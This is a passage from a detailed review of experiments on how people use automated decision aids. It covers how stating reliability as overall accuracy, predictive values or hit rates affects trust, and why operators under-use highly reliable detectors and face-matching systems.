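| Negative predictive value | Chance that a silence is correct | correct rejections / (correct rejections + misses) | 24/26 = 92% |
| Hit rate | Share of threats that produce an alert | hits / (hits + misses) | 13/15 = 87% |
| Correct rejection rate | Share of harmless cases that produce no alert | correct rejections / (correct rejections + false alarms) | 24/35 = 69% |

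The hit rate is the share of threats that trigger an alert, and the positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. A guard who hears an alert needs the positive predictive value, because she doesn't know whether the bag holds a threat. The hit rate doesn't directly help her, but it is more useful to an airport choosing between two detectors, because it describes the detector itself and doesn't depend on how common threats are.

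Overall reliability is an average of the two predictive values, weighted by how often the aid gives an alert and how often it stays silent. In this case, the average of 74% makes alerts seem more reliable than they are and silences seem less reliable. Overall reliability can be high even for a useless device. If one bag in 100 holds a threat, a device that never gives an alert is right 99% of the time.

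### Why most alerts from a 95% detector can be wrong

Suppose a detector gives an alert for 95% of bags with a threat and stays silent for 95% of bags without one, and 1% of bags hold a threat. Out of 10,000 bags, 100 hold a threat, and 95 of those set off an alert. Of the other 9,900, 5% also set off an alert, which adds 495 false alarms. So only 95 of the 590 alerts, or about 16%, are correct.

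Du and colleagues reach the same answer using Bayes' rule, which turns a hit rate into a predictive value. The false alarm rate in the formula is 1 minus the correct rejection rate.

positive predictive value = (hit rate × base rate) / [hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

= (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.16

The same detector would give very different alerts at another base rate, although its overall reliability is 95% in every row of this table.

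| Share of bags with a threat | Alerts that are correct | Silences that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 16% | 99.95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 99.995% |

People find this calculation hard. An operator may not know the base rate, or may know it and leave it out. She may also confuse the chance of an alert given a threat with the chance of a threat given an alert, since both sound like the chance that the detector is right about a threat. Du and colleagues point out that doctors often face the same problem with a new test. A doctor may hear that an HIV test detects 99% of infections and clears 99% of uninfected patients. If one patient in 1,000 is infected, only about 9% of the positive results will be correct.

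Hit rates are nevertheless the easiest figures for a manufacturer to provide, because it can measure them in a laboratory without knowing how common threats are at each airport. Someone who knows the local base rate has to convert them, and repeat the conversion whenever that rate changes. When threats were present in 30% of cases, 54% of alerts from the detector with 13 hits and 11 false alarms were correct. If threats were present in 1% of cases, only 3% of its alerts would be correct.

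### Three groups with three kinds of figure

Earlier experiments gave some reason to think that the kind of figure matters, since Wang's participants benefited from a predictive value while Bagheri and Jamieson's showed no clear benefit from a hit rate. Du and colleagues compared the figures directly in three groups of 20 students. They told one group the aid's overall reliability, another its two predictive values, and the third its hit and correct rejection rates.

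The students did the joystick and drone-photograph task that Schuler and Yang later used, in which checking the photographs takes time away from the joystick. Each 10-second trial was worth up to 10 points for the joystick task and 5 for threat detection. A wrong answer about the threat earned nothing, and a correct report of a threat lost half a point for each second it took.

To make sure everyone understood the figure, the experimenters had each student calculate it from a practice set of counts, with help until the answer was right. The true value then stayed on the screen throughout the task. Each student did 50 trials with the 74% aid and 50 with one that was right 90% of the time, and received feedback after each trial. Threats were present in 30% of the trials, but the students had to estimate that rate themselves.

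Compliance and reliance in these results count only the alerts and silences that students followed without looking at the photographs.

| | Told overall reliability | Told predictive values | Told hit and correct rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weaker aid: stated figures** | 74% | 54% and 92% | 87% and 69% |
| Compliance | 32% | 18% | 33% |
| Reliance | 47% | 84% | 38% |
| Trust (0–100) | 53 | 53 | 59 |
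| Total score per trial (maximum 15) | 10.58 | 10.97 | 9.93 |
| **Better aid: stated figures** | 90% | 78% and 97% | 93% and 89% |
| Compliance | 58% | 48% | 55% |
| Reliance | 80% | 91% | 60% |
| Trust (0–100) | 77 | 72 | 70 |
| Total score per trial (maximum 15) | 12.15 | 12.22 | 11.38 |

The kind of figure significantly affected reliance and total scores, but not compliance or trust. Students who knew the hit and correct rejection rates scored lower than either of the other groups, whose scores did not differ significantly. Almost all the difference came from the joystick task. The groups detected threats about equally well, with accuracies of 84% to 86% with the weaker aid and 90% to 91% with the better one.

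Students may have misread whichever number they had as the chance that the aid's current output was correct, which would explain much of this pattern. For silences from the weaker aid, the three groups' numbers were 92%, 74% and 69%, and the groups accepted 84%, 47% and 38% of silences unchecked. For its alerts, the numbers were 54%, 74% and 87%, and the groups acted on 18%, 32% and 33% without looking. In both cases, the higher a group's number, the more often it accepted the aid's output unchecked, although the differences for alerts could be due to chance.

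This can't be the whole explanation, given the results for the better aid. Its overall reliability was 90% and its correct rejection rate was 89%, yet students who were given the first figure accepted 80% of its silences and those who were given the second accepted only 60%. Some students may have found hit and correct rejection rates so hard to apply that they preferred to look for themselves.

Feedback on every trial did not correct such mistakes within 50 trials. Schuler reanalysed the data and counted how many students checked more than 90% of the weaker aid's silences. In the group given hit and correct rejection rates, this number rose from 6 of 20 in the first half to 11 in the second, even though 24 of the aid's 26 silences were correct. In the group given predictive values, 14 of 20 students had settled on accepting nearly every silence by the second half.

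Students given predictive values were also the only group whose compliance with the better aid's alerts rose, from 36% in the first half to 59% in the second. They may have been cautious at first because a 78% chance of being correct sounds less impressive than 90% or 93%. By the second half, they followed alerts about as often as the others.

### How often should someone follow an aid that is 92% reliable?

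Du and colleagues call the predictive values a "gold standard" for behaviour. On this view, if 92% of silences are correct, an operator should accept 92% of them and check the other 8%, so the 84% reliance of the students given predictive values was close to ideal. But this is a form of probability matching. If 8 silences in 100 are wrong and an operator checks 8 at random, she will find less than one miss on average.

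Whether students should have checked an aid's output depends on how many points they lost by checking and by trusting a wrong output. Schuler compared trials with and without a look at the photographs in a later experiment with 125 people, and estimated that looking lost about 4 points on the joystick task. People who were bad with the joystick may have looked more often, which would distort the estimate, but a pilot study by Du and colleagues gave a similar loss of 3.7 points. With the weaker aid, accepting a silence without looking lost 0.08 × 5 = 0.4 points on average, and acting on an alert without looking lost 0.46 × 5 = 2.3. Both losses are smaller than the loss from looking, so students should have followed every output of both aids without looking.

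Measured against 100%, the students with predictive values still did best when the aid was silent. When it gave an alert, all three groups checked the photographs far too often, and those with predictive values checked most with the weaker aid. Several students told the experimenters that the joystick task was boring and that they preferred checking the photographs, so boredom as well as the reliability figures affected how often they checked.

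The scoring limits what the experiment can show. The best policy was to follow the aid every time, whether an operator knew its overall reliability (74%) or the separate figures for its alerts (54%) and its silences (92%). The predictive values could improve scores only by discouraging needless checks. They would be more useful in a job where only some outputs need checking.

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that an operator loses 10 points for an error and 2 for a check, so a check is worthwhile when an output is between 20% and 80% likely to be correct. An operator who knows only that the weaker aid is 74% reliable will check all 50 of its outputs and lose 100 points. One who knows the predictive values will check the 24 alerts, losing 48 points, and accept the 26 silences, losing 20 points for the two misses. In this example, she loses 68 points in total, about a third less than the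 operator who knows only the overall figure.

The advantage of the overall figure over hit and correct rejection rates is also less certain than it looks. With the weaker aid, students who knew the overall figure looked at the photographs on about 59% of trials, compared with 62% for those who knew the hit and correct rejection rates. At 4 points per look, this should have changed their scores by a little over 0.1 points per trial, but the scores differed by 0.65. The rest of the gap may be due to chance or joystick skill, although the statistical tests adjusted for how well each student had tracked during practice.

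### Did the better figures help or did the worse ones harm?

Every student in the experiment received some figure, so the results can't show whether predictive values improved students' use of the aid, or hit rates worsened it, compared with no figure.

People who did the same task without being told any figure offer a rough comparison. In the experiment with 125 people, Schuler gave one such group an aid whose silences were correct 92% of the time. This group accepted about 48% of the silences unchecked over the first 50 trials, close to the 47% among students who knew the overall reliability of an aid whose silences were correct equally often. This suggests that telling people the predictive values increased reliance, while telling them the overall reliability had little effect. However, another group without a figure accepted only about 20% of silences, although their aid's silences were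 correct 87% of the time. With about 25 people per group and such large differences between individuals, comparisons across experiments can easily mislead.

A more direct comparison comes from the experiment in which Schuler found that people given figures adjusted slightly faster. The aid was correct 67% of the time when it gave an alert and 75% of the time when it stayed silent. One group was told these predictive values as percentages and another as frequencies. Over the last 25 trials, the percentage group averaged 280 points out of a possible 375, the frequency group 284, and people given no figure 276. The kind of information had no significant effect on total scores over the whole experiment.

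A benefit from predictive values would have been hard to detect in this experiment, because the aid's two values were only 8 points apart, adding little to its overall reliability of 70%, and all participants could learn from feedback. The data for the group without a figure came from the earlier experiment, so this comparison, like Bagheri and Jamieson's, could reflect differences between the participants.

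The frequencies were a promising idea because people can work out a predictive value much more easily from counts than from percentages. Schuler describes a study by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) in which 48 physicians worked through four diagnostic problems. The physicians found the correct predictive value in 10% of cases when the information came as probabilities and in 46% when it came as natural frequencies, which are counts of patients, like the counts of bags in the detector example.

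In the drone task, people given frequencies accepted 48% of silences unchecked in the first 25 trials, compared with 29% for those given percentages and 28% for those given no figure. Overall, the groups' reliance did not differ significantly. The number of people who accepted more than 90% of silences did differ significantly, but that test treated each person's results from the four quarters of the experiment as if they came from four different people. In the last quarter alone, 10 of the 26 people given frequencies accepted that many, compared with 5 given percentages and 4 given no figure, and differences of that size could be due to chance.

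Frequencies may have helped less here than in the physicians' problems because the physicians had to calculate a predictive value, while the people in the drone task already had it and only its format varied. Frequencies should help more when an operator has to work out the predictive value from a hit rate and a base rate.

### One average or a figure for each situation?

Predictive values are more specific than an overall figure because they give the reliability of alerts and silences separately. A figure can be even more specific if it covers only particular conditions, as with Talone's robot, or a single case.

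More specific figures help only if they change what the operator does. Suppose that an error again loses 10 points and a check loses 2, and that an aid is right on 95% of cases by day and 65% at night, with equal numbers of each. The aid is right on 80% of cases overall, so following every output loses an average of 2 points per case, the same as checking every output. An operator who knows the two separate figures can follow the aid by day, losing an average of 0.5 points per case, and check it at night, losing 2. This reduces her overall average loss to 1.25 points per case. But if the aid were right on 90% of cases by day and 85% at night, she should follow it at both times, and knowing the separate figures would not reduce her loss.

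McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, compared a single overall reliability figure with continually updated information. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw updates on the system's confidence in its ability to do its task.

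Pilots with the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, even though the other pilots had been given an overall figure for it. Unlike most experiments on stated reliability, this one found a benefit in an outcome that matters in itself, and did so with experienced professionals.

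The updates gave pilots a reason to doubt the aid in particular cases, but some of the benefit may have come from the changing display reminding them that the aid is fallible. A third group whose display changed at random would have separated the two effects, at least in a simulator, where misleading pilots is safe. In either case, the benefit depends on the system's confidence being accurate.

Some alarms convey the same kind of information by having several levels, such as "caution" for a possible threat and "warning" for a likely one. Schuler describes an early test in which Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) compared four-level alarms with ordinary ones while people also did a tracking task. The extra levels helped only when the tracking was difficult. This may be because the levels mainly help people decide when to interrupt the task to look, and interruptions harm a hard task more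 than an easy one. The experiment had roughly 8,000 trials but only six students, so it is weak evidence about people in general.

The way a display presents a figure can also matter. In an experiment by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), which Du and colleagues summarise, participants used a combat identification aid to tell friends from foes, as in Wang's experiment. The display showed the chance that the aid's output was correct as either a pie chart or a random mesh pattern, with this information either integrated or separate. Participants used the aid more appropriately and were better at telling friends from foes with the mesh and with the integrated display.

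Reliability figures seldom improve sensitivity. It may have improved here because an integrated display takes less time to read, which leaves more time to look at the target. The experiment only compared ways of displaying predictive values, so it doesn't show that predictive values are better than an overall figure.

### Showing the aid's reasoning

Another way to help an operator judge a single output is to show her how the aid arrived at it. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 120 missions. The vehicles differed in speed, fuel consumption and how easy they were to detect, and hazards such as thunderstorms could change these values. An aid recommended one vehicle, but it sometimes overlooked a hazard or miscalculated its effect.

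The aid was right in 65% of missions for half of the participants and in 90% for the rest. The experimenters gave participants no exact figures, but described the 65% aid as "only reasonably reliable" and the 90% aid as "highly reliable" but not perfect. Some people saw only the aid's final scores for each vehicle, while others also saw which hazards it had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each. Everyone chose a vehicle, said whether the aid's information was accurate, and then received feedback.

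With the simpler display, people with the 65% aid used its correct recommendations less accurately than people with the 90% aid. With the fuller display, this difference disappeared. People with the fuller display also made their correct decisions faster, in an average of 13.5 seconds compared with 18.0, although they had more to read. They did not trust the aid more than people with the simpler display did.

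Gegoff and colleagues conclude that showing the aid's reasoning prevented the extra under-use of the weaker aid, but they measured more than whether people accepted correct recommendations. A person got credit for accepting one only if she also judged correctly whether the information behind it was accurate. Someone who picked the right vehicle but wrongly thought the aid had miscalculated counted as a failure, even though she had used the recommendation correctly. The fuller display made miscalculations much easier to spot, so part of its benefit may have come from helping people diagnose errors rather than accept good advice. The effect also appeared on the 90 missions identical for both aids, so it didn't arise merely because the weaker aid produced more difficult cases.

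The fuller display did not help people reject wrong recommendations from the 90% aid. They rejected 65% of these with the fuller display and 67% with the simpler one. People who used the fuller display with the 65% aid did somewhat better, rejecting 76% of its wrong recommendations. The rates for the 90% aid are imprecise because it gave inaccurate information in only 12 of the 120 missions, and in some of those it still recommended the right vehicle.

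An explanation can help an operator only if she reads it, and she has less reason to read one from an aid that is nearly always right. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people with the 90% aid examined the fuller display less closely. That would fit with the fact that these people made the fastest correct decisions. The experiment did not record where people looked, so they may instead have studied the display and failed to see the error.

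## Why do operators under-use a highly reliable aid after being told how good it is?

People who know that an aid is right more than 90% of the time still overrule it so often that they do worse than the aid would alone. This happens with both accurate machine-learning models and simple detectors. Du and colleagues' students followed too few alerts whichever reliability figure they had heard, but that may have been because the scoring system hid the best policy. Other researchers have used simpler tasks, in which they can calculate the best score that a person and an aid could reach together.

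### Three experiments with a 93% reliable aid

Bartlett and McCarley asked 113 people to sort samples of a fictional mineral into two strains. Each sample was a square of blue and orange dots, about 52% in one colour and 48% in the other. On some trials, an aid named a colour one second before the image appeared. The researchers told participants that tests had found the aid correct 93% of the time, and that they could disagree with it whenever they wished.

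Everyone practised on 50 images alone and 50 with the aid, then judged 100 more each way. After every answer, the screen showed whether it was right. In the first and third experiments, the aid also gave a number with each answer, and a higher number meant the answer was more likely to be correct. In the third experiment, participants also gained 5 points for each right answer and lost 5 for each wrong one.

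Participants in all three experiments were right on about 84% of images alone and 90% with the aid, but they would have scored 93% by copying the aid without looking at the images. The points made no detectable difference, though this was a weak test of incentives because everyone received $10 whatever they scored.

### The best possible score

d′ measures the distance between the average evidence from an orange image and that from a blue one, in units of the random spread of that evidence. The participants had a d′ of about 2 on their own, and the aid had a d′ of 3. With no bias towards either answer, a d′ of 2 gives 84% correct and a d′ of 3 gives 93%.

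To combine the two sources, multiply the participant's evidence by a weight a and the aid's by a weight b, and add the results. The distance between orange and blue is then 2a + 3b. If the errors of the two sources are independent, they partly cancel, and the spread is √(a² + b²). Distance divided by spread is greatest when each weight is proportional to that source's own d′. With weights of 2 and 3, the distance is 4 + 9 = 13 and the spread is √13, so the combined d′ is 13/√13 = √13, or 3.6. In general,

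team d′ = √(d′ of the person² + d′ of the aid²)

A d′ of 3.6 gives 96% correct. Equal weights give a d′ of (2 + 3)/√2, or 3.5, which is also 96% correct, so the exact weights hardly matter. Not knowing precisely how much better the aid was therefore doesn't explain why participants fell short.

To reach 96%, the participant needs to know how strong the aid's evidence is on each image, but an aid that only names a colour does not provide this information. Meyer and Kuchar (2020) analysed how much such an aid can contribute in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a later experiment, gives their approximation for the best team d′, which subtracts 0.3 × (d′ of the person) × (d′ of the aid) inside the square root. With d′ values of 2 and 3, the result is about 3.3, or 95% correct.

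All these values assume independent errors, as in the mineral task, where the aid failed at random. In a real job, a bag that is hard for the guard to judge may also be hard for the detector, and Meyer and Kuchar warn that such overlap reduces an aid's potential benefit. But operators can match an aid's accuracy by copying it, whether or not its errors overlap with theirs, so the gap between 90% and 93% is firmer evidence of under-use than the gap between 90% and 96%.

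### How far should the aid's answer move the operator?

An operator who hears only "orange" or "blue" can use the answer by demanding less evidence for the colour that the aid has named. This is the contingent criterion model, which Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985. If both colours are equally common and both errors equally bad, her best criterion after each answer is

β = (1 − p) / p

where p is the chance that the image is orange, given what the aid has just answered. She should answer "orange" whenever the dots she sees are at least β times as likely in an orange sample as in a blue one. When a 93% reliable aid answers "orange", β is 0.07/0.93, or about 1/13. She should therefore go against it only if what she sees is at least 13 times as likely in a blue sample. In other words, her eyes alone would have to make her more than 93% sure.

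The criterion c used for the friend-or-foe device is the natural logarithm of β, divided by the participant's d′. The ideal criterion averaged −1.19 after "orange" and +1.19 after "blue", but participants' actual criteria averaged −0.54 and +0.60, about half the ideal size. With criteria of that size, someone with a d′ of 2 would go against the aid when the dots looked only about three times as likely in the other strain as in the one the aid named, as if the aid were right about 76% of the time.

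A half-sized shift has at least two possible causes. The participant may doubt that the aid is as good as the instructions claim, or she may believe the 93% but overestimate her own ability to judge the colour. If she feels 93% sure of a colour when she should be only about 76% sure, she will overrule the aid just as often as someone who doubts it. The shift depends on how much weight she gives the aid relative to her own evidence, so we can't tell from it which weight is wrong. Telling her the aid's reliability can correct only the weight she gives the aid.

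An operator with a d′ of 2 who used the ideal criterion would overrule the aid on three or four images in 100 and be right on two or three of them. If she shifted her criterion only half as far as the ideal, she would overrule the aid on about ten. Participants scored about 3 points below the aid, so a person who overruled it ten times would have been right three or four times and wrong six or seven. An operator who correctly overrules the aid three times in 100 images may well remember those successes and conclude that her checks are worthwhile.

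### Matching, or tossing a coin?

Bartlett and McCarley compared participants' performance with the performance predicted by seven strategies. The table gives six of these strategies, with the accuracy each would give a person with a d′ of 2 and an aid with a d′ of 3. The last column gives the difference between participants' average d′ and the d′ each strategy predicted for them, across all three experiments combined.

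| Strategy | Accuracy | Participants' d′ compared with the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Weight both sources' evidence by its quality | 96% | 1.00 lower |
| Weight both sources' evidence equally | 96% | 0.92 lower |
| Shift the criterion by the ideal amount | 95% | 0.69 lower |
| Always follow whichever source is better | 93% | 0.29 lower |
| Probability matching | 93% | 0.11 lower |
| Toss a coin whenever the two disagree | 89% | 0.27 higher |

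In this version of probability matching, the operator adopts the aid's answer on a random 93% of images and judges the other 7% herself. Participants' average d′ was closest to this prediction. Their average accuracy of 90% was closer to the coin-toss prediction, because the strongest performers influence average d′ more than average accuracy. A person who sided with the aid in about two thirds of disagreements, regardless of how sure she felt, would also score 90%.

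However, participants don't seem to have been probability matching. Someone who matched would judge only seven images in 100 for herself, and her answer would usually agree with the aid's, so she would go against it on only one or two. Participants went against it far more often. Bartlett and McCarley therefore recommend probability matching only as a rough way for designers to predict an aided operator's sensitivity.

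Agreement rates are as misleading here as in the phishing task, because a person who ignored the aid altogether would still agree with it on about 79% of images. Participants seem to have agreed with it on roughly 90%, which could be mistaken for matching.

### Better aids and harder tasks

Under-using an aid loses more performance as the aid becomes more reliable. Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people an aid that was 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The 85% and 96% aids improved performance, but the 60% aid did not. People performed close to the best possible level with the 60% aid and far below it with the 96% aid.

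People can score close to their best with a poor aid without being skilled at using it. Suppose a person with a d′ of 2 treats every aid as if it were right 70% of the time. She scores only half a point below her best possible score with the 60% aid, but about 1.5 points below it with the 85% aid and about 5 points below it with the 96% aid. Her habit is the same with all three, but a better aid could improve her score more, so she loses more by underusing it.

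Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty with 127 participants. Participants fell short of the ideal in every condition, and by the most when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The loss in accuracy was substantial. People depend more on an aid when it is better or when they need it more, but they don't increase their dependence enough.

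*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* seems to contradict this, because in its first experiment an aid raised people's efficiency at judging shapes more when the task was difficult. But that study compared people with their own unaided performance, while Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues compared them with the best they could have done. An operator who is barely better than chance on her own can gain more from a good aid than an expert would and still fall further short of the best she could have done with it.

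The under-use is at least as severe with realistic images as with coloured dots. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) had people search X-ray images of bags for a knife with the help of a 93% reliable aid. Participants performed most like someone who adopts the aid's answer at random half of the time, the least efficient strategy the study considered. Their performance changed little across three experiments that varied how common knives were, how certain people could be about the target, and whether the aid's answer came before or after the image.

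### Face matching

Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, ran five experiments in which participants in the UK decided whether two photographs showed the same person, much as a passport officer does. They judged 84 pairs alone and then another 84 with a simulated facial recognition system, which displayed "same" or "different" under each pair. A real system had classified all the pairs correctly, so the researchers reversed some of its answers to produce the reliability they wanted.

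The table compares people's unaided accuracy with their aid's. The last column shows how much of the gap between the two people closed once they had the aid's answers. Someone who tossed a coin at every disagreement would close half of it.

| Task and aid | Alone | With the aid | The aid by itself | Share of the gap covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dots | 84% | 90% | 93% | about 65% |
| Faces, aid gives answer only | 75.5% | 83.5% | 97.6% | 36% |
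| Faces, aid adds a similarity rating | 76.2% | 86.6% | 97.6% | 49% |
| Faces, less reliable aid | 76.6% | 84.0% | 92.9% | 45% |
| Faces, same aid, figure withheld | 74.3% | 81.2% | 92.9% | 37% |
| Faces, aid errs on easy pairs | 75.3% | 82.9% | 90.5% | 50% |
| Faces, aid errs on hard pairs | 76.5% | 83.1% | 90.5% | 47% |

In every version, people did no better than a coin toss, and in two versions they did much worse. Participants in the second row knew that their aid would be right on 97.6% of pairs, or all but two of the 84, yet they got about 14 wrong. Control groups who judged the second set of pairs without an aid did not improve, so practice doesn't explain the gains.

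Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalysed these data with the same kind of models used for the mineral task. They too found that people's performance came closest to that of the least efficient strategies.

People overruled the system's correct answers and also failed to correct its errors, even obvious ones. In the experiment in the last two rows, one version of the aid was wrong only on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly without help. Participants shown the aid's wrong answers judged those pairs less accurately than other people had unaided. They also gained no more from this aid than from one that was wrong on the hardest pairs. Carragher and Hancock had expected participants to catch the easy errors and so be more accurate than the aid.

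### A small shift or an inconsistent one?

Shifting their criterion too little every time doesn't account for all of the operators' loss. In the mineral task, someone with a d′ of 2 who made half the ideal shift on every image would score 92%, not 90%. If a consistently small shift were the only problem, stating the aid's reliability more forcefully might be enough to correct it.

Differences between people could explain the remaining two points. If half of the participants ignored the aid and the other half shifted by nearly the ideal amount, the average shift would still be about half the ideal. Average accuracy would be about 90%, because those who ignored the aid would lose far more accuracy than the others gained.

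Bartlett and McCarley tested a model in which each participant has a fixed probability of deferring to the aid when they disagree with it, however sure they are. It fitted the data as well as the contingent criterion model did. The best fit spread these probabilities evenly between 0 and 100%. The researchers thought it unlikely that people have no shared tendency, and preferred the account in which everyone shifts their criterion too little. They noted that people in other detection tasks also shift too little when events become more common or errors are penalized more heavily, a pattern known as "sluggish beta". But the narrow range they report is for the average shift, and individuals could still differ widely.

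The two accounts predict different behaviour when the operator's own evidence is strong. If she shifts her criterion, she will overrule the aid mainly in those cases, but if she defers to the aid at random, the strength of her evidence makes no difference. Varying the difficulty of the task therefore helps to tell the accounts apart. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) did this in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, using two experiments in which people judged from numerical readings whether a signal was present. They made the task easier for some participants by setting the average readings for "signal" and "no signal" further apart.

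The best model was a mixture of two strategies. On each trial, the participant chooses at random between shifting her criterion and deferring to the aid with a fixed probability. People's behaviour was therefore inefficient in more than one way. Telling someone how reliable the aid is could in principle lead her to shift her criterion further, but it seems less likely to stop her switching strategies from one trial to the next.

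### Do operators overrate themselves?

Overconfidence is an obvious possible cause, since operators who think they are as good as the aid have no reason to defer to it. On this account, people use an aid only if their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. Feedback should then improve their use of a good aid by raising their trust, lowering their self-confidence or both.

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, by Wiczorek and Meyer, tested this with 80 students at Tel Aviv University, who picked out faulty products in pictures by the length of a bar. Working alone, the students had an average d′ of 1.79. Half then worked with an aid that was better than they were (d′ of 2.6, correct 90% of the time), and half with one that was worse (d′ of 1.05, correct 70% of the time). Everyone practised with the aid on 80 pictures and got feedback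 on each one. They then judged 200 more, and only half of the students still got feedback.

| Students with the 90% reliable aid | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion shift after a red signal | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Criterion shift after a green signal | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| d′ with the aid | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Trust in the aid (1–5) | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Confidence in own decisions (1–5) | 4.0 | 3.2 |

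For an aid this reliable and students this accurate, the ideal shift is about 1.2. Without feedback, students shifted by only half to two thirds of that and did little better than they had alone. With feedback, they shifted by almost the ideal amount and did much better. Their d′ was still slightly below the aid's, and well below the 2.9 or so that a perfect user could have reached. Their average shift was about right, so they must have lost sensitivity in some other way, perhaps by shifting too much on some occasions and too little on others. Shifts also varied greatly between students.

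Feedback on every decision did not have this effect in the mineral task, where people shifted only half as far as they should have. The difference may be that Wiczorek and Meyer's students had longer to learn, since they judged 280 pictures with their aid, compared with 150 images in the mineral task. Their aid was also a little less reliable, so it called for a slightly smaller shift relative to their own skill.

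Students reported more confidence with feedback than without it, and their trust in the aid was almost the same, so the improvement from feedback does not seem to have come from students becoming less confident in themselves. However, the researchers asked about confidence after students had worked with the aid, so students may have rated the decisions they made with it rather than their own ability. All the students had also practised with feedback beforehand, which may already have removed any initial overconfidence.

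One clear sign of miscalibration was that, before the main session, students rated their confidence in their own decisions at 3.5 and their trust in the better aid at 3.4, although the aid was much more accurate. But students with more confidence in their own decisions did not use the aid any less. Students who trusted the aid more relied on it more when it gave a green signal (a correlation of 0.31) and achieved a higher d′.

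This contrast between trust and confidence is weaker than it looks. The correlations cover all 80 students, half of whom had a much better aid than the rest. Students with the better aid both trusted it more and used it more, which alone would produce a correlation between trust and use. The difference between aids could not have produced a similar correlation for confidence, because the researchers measured confidence before anyone had seen an aid. With 80 students, they could also have missed a modest effect of confidence.

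Evidence from face matching is more compatible with overconfidence as an explanation. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people whose trust in the system was high relative to their confidence in themselves improved more with its help, but were also more likely to accept its errors. Even those who trusted the system did worse on average than it did alone, so a lack of trust can't be the only problem.

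### Feeling obliged to contribute

Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat the aid as a colleague and try to do their part. Because the task is theirs and the aid is there to assist, operators may feel they ought to contribute even when they have nothing to add. The same attitude would lead them to take some advice from a poor colleague out of courtesy. This could explain why students with the worse aid partly followed it, although their d′ with it fell to 1.6. In a study of human advice that Wiczorek and Meyer cite, experts accepted about 20% of novices' suggestions, and even novices accepted no more than 40% of the advice they received.

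The product-inspection experiment could not test this explanation because all its participants had the same responsibility. But the instructions in other experiments make it plausible. Bartlett and McCarley asked participants to use their own best judgement, and Carragher and Hancock asked theirs to correct the system when they thought it was wrong. A participant given such an instruction may feel that she isn't doing her job if she agrees with the computer 84 times in a row. Researchers could easily repeat these experiments with an instruction to follow the aid unless it was plainly mistaken, and see how much of the under-use remained.

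### Knowing which answers to doubt

An operator who is told that an aid is 93% reliable still doesn't know which of its answers are wrong, so whenever they disagree with it, they can suppose that this is one of its seven errors in 100. In the mineral task, a participant's own judgment would differ from the aid's on about 21 images in 100, and the aid would be wrong on only about six of these.

If this were the main obstacle, people should do better when the aid indicates how sure it is, as the ratings did in the first and third mineral experiments. Given how the researchers generated the ratings, answers rated below 0.5 were wrong about a third of the time, and those rated higher were wrong about one time in 40. A participant could have followed every answer rated above 0.5 and judged the rest herself. With a d′ of 2, she would have scored nearly 96%, almost the best possible result, without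 any arithmetic.

Yet the ratings didn't help. The aid raised participants' d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in the two experiments with ratings, and by 0.55 in the one without. Bartlett and McCarley suspect that people ignored the ratings to avoid having to read and remember one more thing. *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* reports their follow-up experiment, in which changing the format of the aid's advice didn't improve people's use of it either. The similarity ratings in the face-matching experiments produced a somewhat larger gain in accuracy, but the difference was not statistically significant.

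Participants may not have known what the ratings meant. They were told only that higher was better, and 50 practice images with the aid would have included about seven answers rated below 0.5, two of them wrong, which is too few to learn a precise cut-off. Using a label such as "wrong one time in three" would have been a fairer test of whether people can use case-by-case reliability. Pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's study did benefit from updates on their system's confidence.

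People can combine two opinions reasonably well when they work with another person. McCarley, in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reported that pairs of people were much more efficient than people working with an aid, even when the aid gave estimates of its certainty. Two people can discuss a case and ask each other why they are so sure, which an operator can't do with an aid that only displays a number.

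Another solution is to stop asking the operator to combine her own judgement with the system's. Carragher and Hancock describe research on "fusion", in which the person and the system judge each pair of faces separately and a formula averages their judgements. The average can be more accurate than either source alone. The operator has to answer before she sees the system's answer, so a wrong answer from the system can't sway her. But she also can't stop an absurd mistake unless the organisation gives her a separate way to report it.

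### What these experiments show about disclosure

The benchmark experiments by Bartlett, McCarley and their co-workers are poor evidence about whether disclosure helps. In the mineral task, everyone was told the 93% figure, and participants might have done even worse without it. The experiment does show that even with both an accurate figure and immediate feedback, people can still make poor use of an aid that performs better than they do.

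Carragher and Hancock came closer to testing whether the exact figure matters. In one experiment, they told 45 people that their system was right on 92.9% of pairs. In the next, they told 52 people using the same system only that it would be correct on "most" trials. Accuracy rose by 7.4 percentage points for those who knew the figure and 7.0 points for those who didn't.

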